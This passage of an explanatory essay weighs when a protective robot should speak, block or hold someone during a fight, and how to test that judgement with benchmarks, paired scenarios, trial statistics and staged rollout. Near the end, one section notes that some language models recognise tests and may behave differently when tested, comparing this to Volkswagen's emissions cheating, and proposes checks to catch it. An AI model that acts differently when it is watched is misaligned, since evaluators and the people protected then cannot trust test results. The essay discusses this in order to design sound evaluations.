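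The formula also assumes that the robot holds the right person. Suppose holding the victim prevents nothing and does the same 60 units of harm as holding someone when there is no assault. Even if the assault is certain, the robot should hold a man only if it is more than 86% sure he is the attacker. Otherwise it should block. The true figure is probably higher, because holding the victim also helps his attacker.

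### Can rights go into a sum?

Many people would object to the row for deadly harm, which allows a robot to pin a man to the wall when there is an 85% chance that he has done nothing. The calculation favours pinning him because a stabbing is so bad. They would argue that an innocent man has a right not to be pinned, and that he doesn't lose it just because somebody else might be in great danger, so the robot shouldn't weigh his freedom against other people's safety at all.

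Engineers have a practical reason to prefer weighing consequences. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a simulation can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties.

But designers can add absolute limits to the formula. The robot first rules out every action that would break a limit, then uses the formula to choose among the rest. For example, its limits might forbid it from ever pressing on anyone's neck or chest, or from holding anyone when p is below 0.9, whatever the harm at stake. With those limits, it would block a possible stabbing whenever p is between 0.02 and 0.9.

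This only partly meets the objection. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, a limit of 0.9 still means that up to one in ten of the people it holds may be innocent, and someone who thinks rights can't be traded will ask why that is acceptable. But human defenders aren't certain either, and a ban on any risk of holding an innocent person would stop anyone from restraining an attacker. The ban on pressing on necks doesn't have this problem, because it protects guilty and innocent people alike.

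Limits on what the robot may do need protection from the rest of its software. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, but they have not built it. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues combine simulated predictions with a separate layer of ethical reasoning, designed so that engineers can verify it. Verification can show that the software obeys a rule such as "never hold a bystander", but not that the robot has correctly identified the bystander.

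### Asking a person when a fight lasts seconds

A robot can also refer the decision to a human operator by sending live video and a proposed action. The operator then approves the action, refuses it or takes control. The best evidence for this comes from *AutoRT*, where operators caught all 14 unsuitable chores that the model had failed to reject. One person could supervise three to five moving robots, but the operators were judging chores, which can wait for an operator's decision.

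Newer models can request human help on their own. According to Parada, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether a model does this when it is uncertain. In a fight, a request helps only if somebody answers quickly, and when remote approval fails, it is usually because the answer comes too late.

Suppose it takes seven seconds to connect to an operator, show her the scene and get an answer, and that half the harm happens in that time. The share of harm that holding prevents then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the net benefit of holding becomes 85p − 60. Even if the assault is certain (p = 1), this is 25, compared with 48 for blocking at once, so a robot that waited for permission to hold someone would do worse than one that stepped in the way.

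The robot should therefore be able to speak and block without approval, and need the operator's approval only to hold someone. It can call her when the quarrel starts, so that she is already watching if someone throws a punch. If she doesn't answer, or the connection drops, it keeps blocking but doesn't hold anyone. This will sometimes fail to protect a victim whose attacker gets around the robot. Letting the robot hold people unless the operator objects would be faster, but a distracted operator would then approve every hold by default.

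Staff can also make part of the decision in advance. At the start of a shift, a nurse who knows that one resident panics when anyone grips him could allow the robot to block him but not hold him.

Software may be better than a remote operator at keeping up with events. Jindal and colleagues showed AI-generated videos of accidents to models and asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human raters' on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos. Smaller, faster models, which could run on the robot itself, generally did worse on the benchmark. The task was easier than a robot's would be, because the video showed how the accident unfolded and nobody was trying to hurt anyone.

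### When to let go

Winfield's robot needed no special rule to stop intervening. Its software recalculated every half-second, and once the one it was protecting was out of danger, it returned to its original course. A robot that is holding someone could rerun the formula in the same way. Here p is the probability that the person will attack again if released, and H is the harm he could still do. If the victim has left the corridor and nobody else is in danger, H is close to zero and the robot should let him go, however angry he is.

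The harm done by holding also grows with time. At p = 0.9, holding is worth 52.5 and blocking 42.4. If each second of holding adds one unit of harm, holding loses its advantage over blocking after about ten seconds.

Constant recalculation could make the robot dither again. If p wavered around 0.75, it would grab a man's arm, let go and grab it again. Designers can avoid this by setting a higher threshold for starting a hold than for continuing one, such as 0.85 to start and 0.75 to continue. The robot would miss some justified holds, but it would still let go once blocking became the better choice.

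Regardless of the formula, the robot should let go if the person goes limp or seems to be struggling for breath, if a staff member tells it to, or when a fixed time runs out.

After letting go of the man, the robot can step back into his path to block him. He may well hit the robot, but it should take hold of him again only if he moves to attack a person.

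## How could its judgement be tested before deployment?

Nobody has measured how often any of these designs would choose the wrong response in a real fight. A developer needs to find out before the robot meets residents or shoppers. Most existing safety tests for embodied AI measure whether a robot refuses instructions to do harm. They are of limited help here because a robot that sees a man hit a woman has to decide what to do without any instruction.

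### What existing tests measure

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced EmbodyGuard, a set of 942 written household scenarios. Some contain a malicious command that the model should refuse, such as cutting the cable that supports a television. Others contain an ordinary request with a hidden danger, such as toasting a sandwich that is still in a flammable wrapper. The model should agree but plan to remove the wrapper first. The best of 13 models, OpenAI's o1, produced a full plan that worked 44.7% of the time, though newer models probably do better.

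In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models dangerous instructions in 3,403 scenarios and counted how often each model carried them out. The rate ranged from 9% for GPT-5.2 to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the seven categories covers physical contact with people and animals, but only as a harm to avoid. A robot that never touched anyone would get a perfect score in that category, even if it did nothing while one man strangled another.

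Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are broader in scope. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which tests whether models can recognise undesirable instructions, such as telling a recycling robot to ignore the child beside it and crush the rubbish. The researchers collected 1,140 human labels for a test set of 2,273 instructions.

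The second version comes closest to testing when to intervene, because Jindal and colleagues asked models for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented an injury. They included 193 videos in which nobody was realistically going to get hurt and 94 in which somebody was, so a model that expected injuries everywhere would do badly. But the videos show accidents rather than people harming each other. The results also revealed a weakness of written tests, as the gap in accuracy between recognising a risk in text and recognising it in video was 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1.

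The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and recognises impossible tasks, as well as whether it asks for help, according to Parada. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also reports tests of how well the model detects people nearby, but success there means stopping, not stepping in. (Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that even stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature.)

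None of these benchmarks has a category for intervening between people. A few of the thousands of scenarios may be relevant, especially among the science-fiction dilemmas, but an overall score wouldn't show how a model handled them.

EmbodiSafety, by Cui and colleagues, offers a better format. A model has to choose a type of response, such as refusing, asking a clarifying question, going ahead within limits or handing over to a person. It must also name its next action and the source of the risk. A tester could replace these response types with the six levels of intervention, but would also need to rewrite the cases, because each one starts with a user's goal.

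### Does the robot act at the right moment?

Two studies from late 2026 tested systems that had to decide when to act. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 60 cases with a small robot called Reachy Mini. They gave each system general responsibilities but did not tell it what would happen. In the 20 cases that called for a warning, the average error in response timing was 1.26 seconds for ProAgent, the researchers' own system, 1.62 for Gemini 3, 4.08 for GPT-6-Astra and 21.39 for Claude Fable 5.

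An average score treats early and late responses alike, but they are different mistakes for a protective robot. An early warning does little harm, while an early hold means gripping somebody who hasn't done anything. When Yang and colleagues tested ProAgent's timing software on 250 questions about recorded video, it responded on time in 143 cases, too early in 71 and too late in 10, and missed 26. Most of its errors were therefore early responses, which are the more serious kind when a robot holds people.

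ProAgent also spoke outside the expected moments. On 200 ordinary videos, with only a general role such as cooking assistant, it did this 0.18 times a minute, or about 11 times an hour. Some of those remarks may have been useful, since the researchers had not marked every moment when help would be welcome. Unneeded remarks at that rate would be annoying, but a robot that blocked people needlessly that often would be unusable. GPT-6, Gemini and Claude were slow in this test, taking about 15 to 20 seconds to produce their first words, partly because they ran on remote servers.

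Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, tested five commercial AI services on when to offer help and when to leave people alone. In the test, 100 clips showed a danger, such as a child climbing a shelf behind a carer's back, and the service was supposed to speak up. Another 50 showed people reading, chatting or using their phones, and it was supposed to stay quiet.

| Service | Spoke when there was a danger | Spoke when nothing was wrong |
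|---|---|---|
| Qwen Omni | 31% | 50% |
| Doubao | 24% | 22% |
| Gemini Live | 17% | 24% |
| GPT Realtime | 49% | 66% |
| MOSS | 20% | 42% |

Four of the five services spoke more often in the harmless clips than in the dangerous ones, so they did worse than chance at telling the two apart. One possible reason is that they answered people who were talking to each other in some of the harmless clips.

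The errors reversed when Feng and colleagues added a spoken question after each clip, asking whether the system should step in. The services handled the harmless clips fairly well, averaging 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3, but scored only 0.2 to 1.6 on the dangerous ones. So the same service can seem to step in too often or too rarely depending on how the test is run. Testers should therefore run a protective robot as it would run once deployed, with nobody asking it what to do.

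Feng and colleagues also tested withdrawal, using 50 clips in which a person declined an offer of help. The services that replied mostly did so politely, scoring at least 2.5 out of 3. These scores are little help in predicting whether a robot would let go of someone. A shopper's "no, thank you" is easy to understand, but an attacker and a wrongly held victim will both shout "get off me", so the words alone don't show whether the robot should let go.

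### List what could go wrong

No single test would fill these gaps, so a developer needs a series of them, beginning with those that can't hurt anyone. The cheapest of these is a hazard analysis, in which engineers and people who know the site list the ways each of the robot's actions could injure someone. For each level of intervention, they consider what happens if the robot acts when it shouldn't, fails to act when it should, acts at the wrong moment, or stops too early or too late.

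For blocking in a care home, the list might include knocking over a resident's walking frame, arriving after the blow, and still standing in the doorway when a nurse needs to get through. Each item then becomes a scenario for later tests. The group should also decide which levels the robot may never use at this site, which a benchmark score cannot settle. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, similarly argues that passing ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify the whole system or establish what a particular robot may do in a particular place.

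A hazard analysis can't show how likely any of these failures is, and it will miss the ones its participants don't think of. A night nurse or a resident's daughter would probably spot more of those than another engineer would.

### Change one fact at a time

A robot can score well for the wrong reasons. If most assaults in a test are loud and most games are quiet, software that responds to noise will pass but will ignore a silent strangling. Testers can expose this with paired scenarios, staging the same scene twice with one fact changed.

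| What changes | One version | The other version | Should the response change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play or assault | A boy lets go when his friend taps his arm | He feels the tap and keeps squeezing | Yes |
| Attacker or victim | A woman hits a man to escape his grip | A man grips a woman's wrists to stop her hitting him | Yes |
| Ability to hear | A man hears an order to step back and ignores it | A deaf man doesn't hear the order | Yes |
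| Skin colour | A white actor attacks a Black actor | The actors swap roles | Only in whom the robot obstructs |

The robot should pass a pair only if it gets both versions right. Software that always intervenes would get half of the play-or-assault scenes right but would pass none of the pairs. A robot that got each scene right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would pass 64% of the pairs.

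Feng and colleagues use matched contrasts for conversation, for example by changing whom a speaker is addressing while keeping the words similar. A developer could apply the same method to violence.

Pairs are also a good way to look for bias. Suppose testers film 200 pairs in which a Black and a white actor swap the roles of attacker and victim. In 15 pairs, the robot makes a mistake only when the Black actor is the victim, and in five, only when the white actor is. If skin colour made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of bias, even though the robot judged the other 180 pairs consistently.

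Paired scenarios can't show how often the robot will be right in a real care home. Half of the play-or-assault scenes are assaults by design, whereas almost none of the physical contact there is assault.

### Who decides the right answer?

The script of a staged scene specifies who is attacking whom but not what the robot should do, so testers need people to label the acceptable responses.

The panel of labellers should include care staff, who know what an ordinary lift out of bed looks like, and guards, who know how a quarrel looks just before it turns into a fight. But a panel of guards alone could make the robot too ready to act, if guards resemble the British police officers who predicted crime more readily than the public did. Disabled people should be included because they may recognise harmless movements that other labellers would take for aggression. The panel also needs people whom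 a robot is likely to misjudge, such as Black teenagers, and people who have been assaulted and know the harm that can follow when nobody intervenes.

These groups will disagree. Most benchmark designers discard disputed cases. For EmbodyGuard, two annotators reviewed about 1,400 scenarios, and Son and colleagues rejected every scenario on which the two disagreed. After scenarios with other faults were also removed, about 900 remained. Jindal and colleagues kept only videos on which at least three of five raters agreed and the raters' estimates of the last safe moment were close together. Discarding disputed cases makes scoring cleaner, but it removes the cases in which a robot most needs guidance, and a deployed robot will still face them.

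Testers would do better to keep the disputed cases and record who disagreed, because a simple majority can hide a serious objection. If nine out of ten care workers accept a hold but only two out of ten disabled labellers do, the hold wins by 11 votes to 9. Testers could instead count a response as acceptable only if most people in every group accept it, which in this case might leave blocking as the strongest acceptable response. This gives every group a veto and may make the robot too passive, so testers should also ask whether each group would accept the robot doing nothing.

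### Simulations, actors and dummies

In simulation, a developer can run thousands of fights overnight, including stabbings that nobody could safely stage. This is a good way to find faults in the robot's decision rules, such as switching back and forth between two people until it is too late to help either. Simulation gives much weaker evidence about perception, because simulated people don't look or move quite like real ones. AI-generated video has the same problem. Jindal and colleagues had to discard clips that broke the laws of physics, and all the danger clips in Feng and colleagues' test came from AI models.

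Virtual reality puts a real person into the simulated scene, so testers can see whether people walk around a blocking robot, freeze or hit it. McClurg and Wagner's school-shooting experiment shows that researchers can study even extreme violence this way, though 13 of the 172 participants stopped because of physical discomfort and seven because of emotional discomfort. Participants rated how seriously they took the task at 4.35 out of 5, but people may overrate their own seriousness. A headset also can't reproduce the weight of a robot leaning on someone.

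The next stage needs a real robot and trained actors. The robot should move slowly enough to stay within the pain limits for accidental contact, every actor should have a word that ends the scene, and a tester should have a button that makes the robot let go. These trials show whether the robot's own cameras and microphones pick up what matters when its arm blocks the view and several people are shouting.

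Filming with cameras worn by people is cheaper than filming with robots. Feng and colleagues recorded 529 acted sessions with AI glasses to avoid setting up a robot for each one, and another 130 with humanoids. Glasses are a sensible choice for collecting many different scenes early on, but their footage doesn't show how a robot's own movement affects what it sees, or how people react to the robot.

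Actors staging an assault pull their punches, so a very perceptive robot might correctly conclude that nobody is in danger and do nothing. The testers would then record a missed assault. Using actors in padding who land real but light blows would reduce this problem, but they can't reproduce drunkenness, real rage or the brittle bones of an 85-year-old.

A robot should first try a full-strength hold on a dummy with sensors that measure force on the chest, neck and limbs. Testers should spend most of their time on things going wrong. They can cut the power during a hold, drop the connection to the operator, push the robot over, or make a struggling dummy suddenly go limp, and time how long the robot takes to let go.

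Like the laboratory studies of restraint, dummy trials can prove a hold dangerous but not safe. They also reveal very little about judgement, because a robot that releases a dummy perfectly every time could still seize the wrong person.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a robot got through 300 staged scenes without once holding the wrong person, that would suggest such mistakes are uncommon in similar scenes, but it wouldn't show that the robot will never make one.

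If the robot fails in a fraction p of trials, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 clean trials it is about 1%, so the developer can say that the robot probably fails less than once in 100 trials. To support "less than once in 1,000", it would need about 3,000 clean trials. Any failure raises the bound:

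| Failures | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | About 775 |

A rule that allows no failures will reject many good robots. A robot that fails once in 1,000 trials has only a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If the assessor runs 630 trials and allows two failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1%, but the same robot has a 97% chance of passing.

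Retries make the test easier to pass by luck. A robot that fails in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test. If its manufacturer may try again after each failed test, it has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The assessor should therefore count every attempt, including any that the manufacturer calls practice.

The trials must also be independent. Testing ten robots with the same software on the same 30 scenes is closer to running 30 trials than 300. The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* points out that robots sharing a model's weights fail in the same way at the same moment. To get 300 useful trials, testers need to vary the actors, rooms, lighting and scripts. Even then, the bound applies only to situations like the ones they staged.

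### Separate pass marks for different mistakes

The robot should have to pass separate tests for false alarms, for missed assaults, and for holding the victim instead of the attacker. A good result on one shouldn't make up for a bad result on another. A single accuracy score would be almost useless, because if 1 in 10,000 contacts is an assault, a robot that never intervenes is right 99.99% of the time. Testing only for missed assaults wouldn't be enough either, because a robot could pass by grabbing everybody.

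The pass mark for false alarms should also depend on the level of intervention. In the care home from the earlier example, 100 residents have 150,000 physical contacts a month. If the robot misjudges 1 in 10,500 harmless contacts, it will raise about 14 false alarms a month. A nurse could tolerate 14 mistaken alerts, but it would be unacceptable for the robot to wrongly hold someone that often.

If the home would accept one wrongful hold in five years, the robot could wrongly hold someone in at most 1 in 9 million contacts. To support a claim that its error rate is that low, it would have to go through 27 million contacts without deciding to hold anyone harmless. This would take 15 years in one home, or a month in 180 homes.

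The pass mark for missed assaults can be less strict, because when a robot misses an assault, the victim is often no worse off than if the robot hadn't been there. That stops being true once staff rely on the robot and spend less time in the corridor.

### Watching without acting

The best test for false alarms is shadow mode, in which the robot's software runs in the real building and records what it would have done. The test uses the real lighting, residents and base rate. To support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,500, the robot must judge about 31,500 harmless contacts without a false alarm. If it could see every contact in that home, this would take less than a week.

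A week is still too short, because the contacts come from the same 100 people. If the robot mistakes one man's tremor for a punch, it will do so repeatedly, but a test during a week when he is in hospital will miss the error. Testing for several months in several homes would be more convincing.

Shadow mode is far too slow for measuring how often the robot misses assaults. If one contact in 10,000 is an assault, the home has about 15 assaults a month. To support a miss rate below 5%, the robot must catch 60 in a row, which takes four months. A rate below 1% requires 300 in a row, which takes 20 months, or nearly six years if only one contact in 34,000 is an assault. Most of the assaults would be slaps and shoves, so the trial might not include any attacks with a weapon.

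Testers also can't count an assault as a miss if neither the robot nor the staff noticed it. Incident reports won't solve this, since they left out most of the aggression in the New York assisted-living study. Reviewers could watch random samples of the footage the robot ignored, but they would have to watch about 10,000 contacts to find one assault.

It makes sense to measure false alarms mainly on site and missed assaults mainly with actors and simulations. The weak point is the assumption that a robot which recognises acted assaults will recognise real ones. Real assaults in shadow mode will be too few to give a precise miss rate, but they are a valuable check on this assumption.

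Shadow mode, in which the robot only records what it would have done, can't show how people would have reacted. If the robot would have stepped in front of an angry man, nobody knows whether he would have turned away or hit it. It would also be hard to justify ethically a robot that recorded a beating and called no one. One solution is to let the robot send real alerts from the beginning and limit shadow mode to speaking, blocking and holding.

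### Release one level at a time

After alerts, the home could let the robot speak, then block, and only much later, if ever, hold or separate people. At each step, the robot would use the levels it has passed while the next one runs in shadow mode. If someone is seriously hurt, or the robot holds the wrong person, it should go back to a lower level until investigators know why.

This order limits the damage from mistakes and produces evidence that no earlier stage can. While the robot may only speak, the home learns how often a spoken command stops a real quarrel. Once the robot may block, the home learns how much harm blocking prevents, and the case for letting it hold people depends largely on that. Several homes could introduce each level one after another, with the order of the homes chosen at random, as the police in Louisville did with their training.

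The rule about clean trials also applies here. A robot that blocks ten people a month needs 30 months to reach 300 blocks without a serious injury. Robots in twenty homes would together reach 300 in six weeks, but a fault in their shared software could then injure people in all twenty. Developers should start with a few homes and add more as the number of blocks without a serious injury grows.

### Robots that recognise a test, and robots that change

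Some language models can tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. A robot could recognise a test from many clues, such as crash mats, a dummy in the corridor or the same six actors every day. It might then behave more carefully than it would at work, or use more force if it concludes that nobody can really get hurt.

Software can distinguish tests from normal use without sophisticated reasoning. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A robot trained on footage in which fights always took place on mats could accidentally learn to intervene only when mats are present, as they might be in a staged test.

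Testers can check for this by running the same scene with and without the mats and comparing the responses. They can also compare the robot's false-alarm rate in the laboratory with its rate in shadow mode. A surprise test with actors in a working shop would be more realistic, but it could terrify customers or draw them into the fight. An empty wing of a care home is a better place, if the staff have agreed to tests on days they don't know in advance.

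The robot also needs retesting after software updates. If it depends on a remote model that another company runs, that company can update the model without the robot's maker doing anything, so the maker should use a fixed version.

After an update, the developer can avoid repeating six months of shadow mode by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and reviewing only the cases where they differ. If they disagree about 200 of a million recorded contacts, people can review all 200 in a day or two. This finds new mistakes efficiently but misses those that both versions make. A change to the hands or the grip also needs new dummy trials. The assessor should keep some scenes secret, because a developer who sees the same test after every update will gradually fit the robot to it.

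### Who should set the pass mark?

Somebody other than the manufacturer should run the examination, as with security guards. Choosing the pass mark is a separate job and not really an engineering one, because whoever decides that one wrongful hold in five years is acceptable is deciding how much risk some residents should bear so that others are safer. Residents who need the most help would bear more of that risk.

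A regulator could set a minimum pass mark for each level of intervention, so that manufacturers can't shop around for a lenient examiner. Each site could demand more. A home for people with brittle bones might require a higher pass mark for blocking than a railway station would, after asking residents and their families. Leaving the whole decision to the site would be a mistake, because a home short of staff has a strong reason to accept a bad robot.

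To compare the robot with people, assessors could put nurses and guards through the same staged scenes and count how often they restrain the wrong person. If the robot does worse than a newly trained guard, there is little reason to let it restrain people. Doing slightly better may not be enough either, because a fault in the robot's judgement could affect every building that uses the same software, while a guard's bad habit affects only the place where that guard works.

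Whoever sets the pass mark should publish it before the trials begin. Otherwise, a manufacturer that learns its robot restrains the wrong person in 3% of trials will find it easy to justify that rate.
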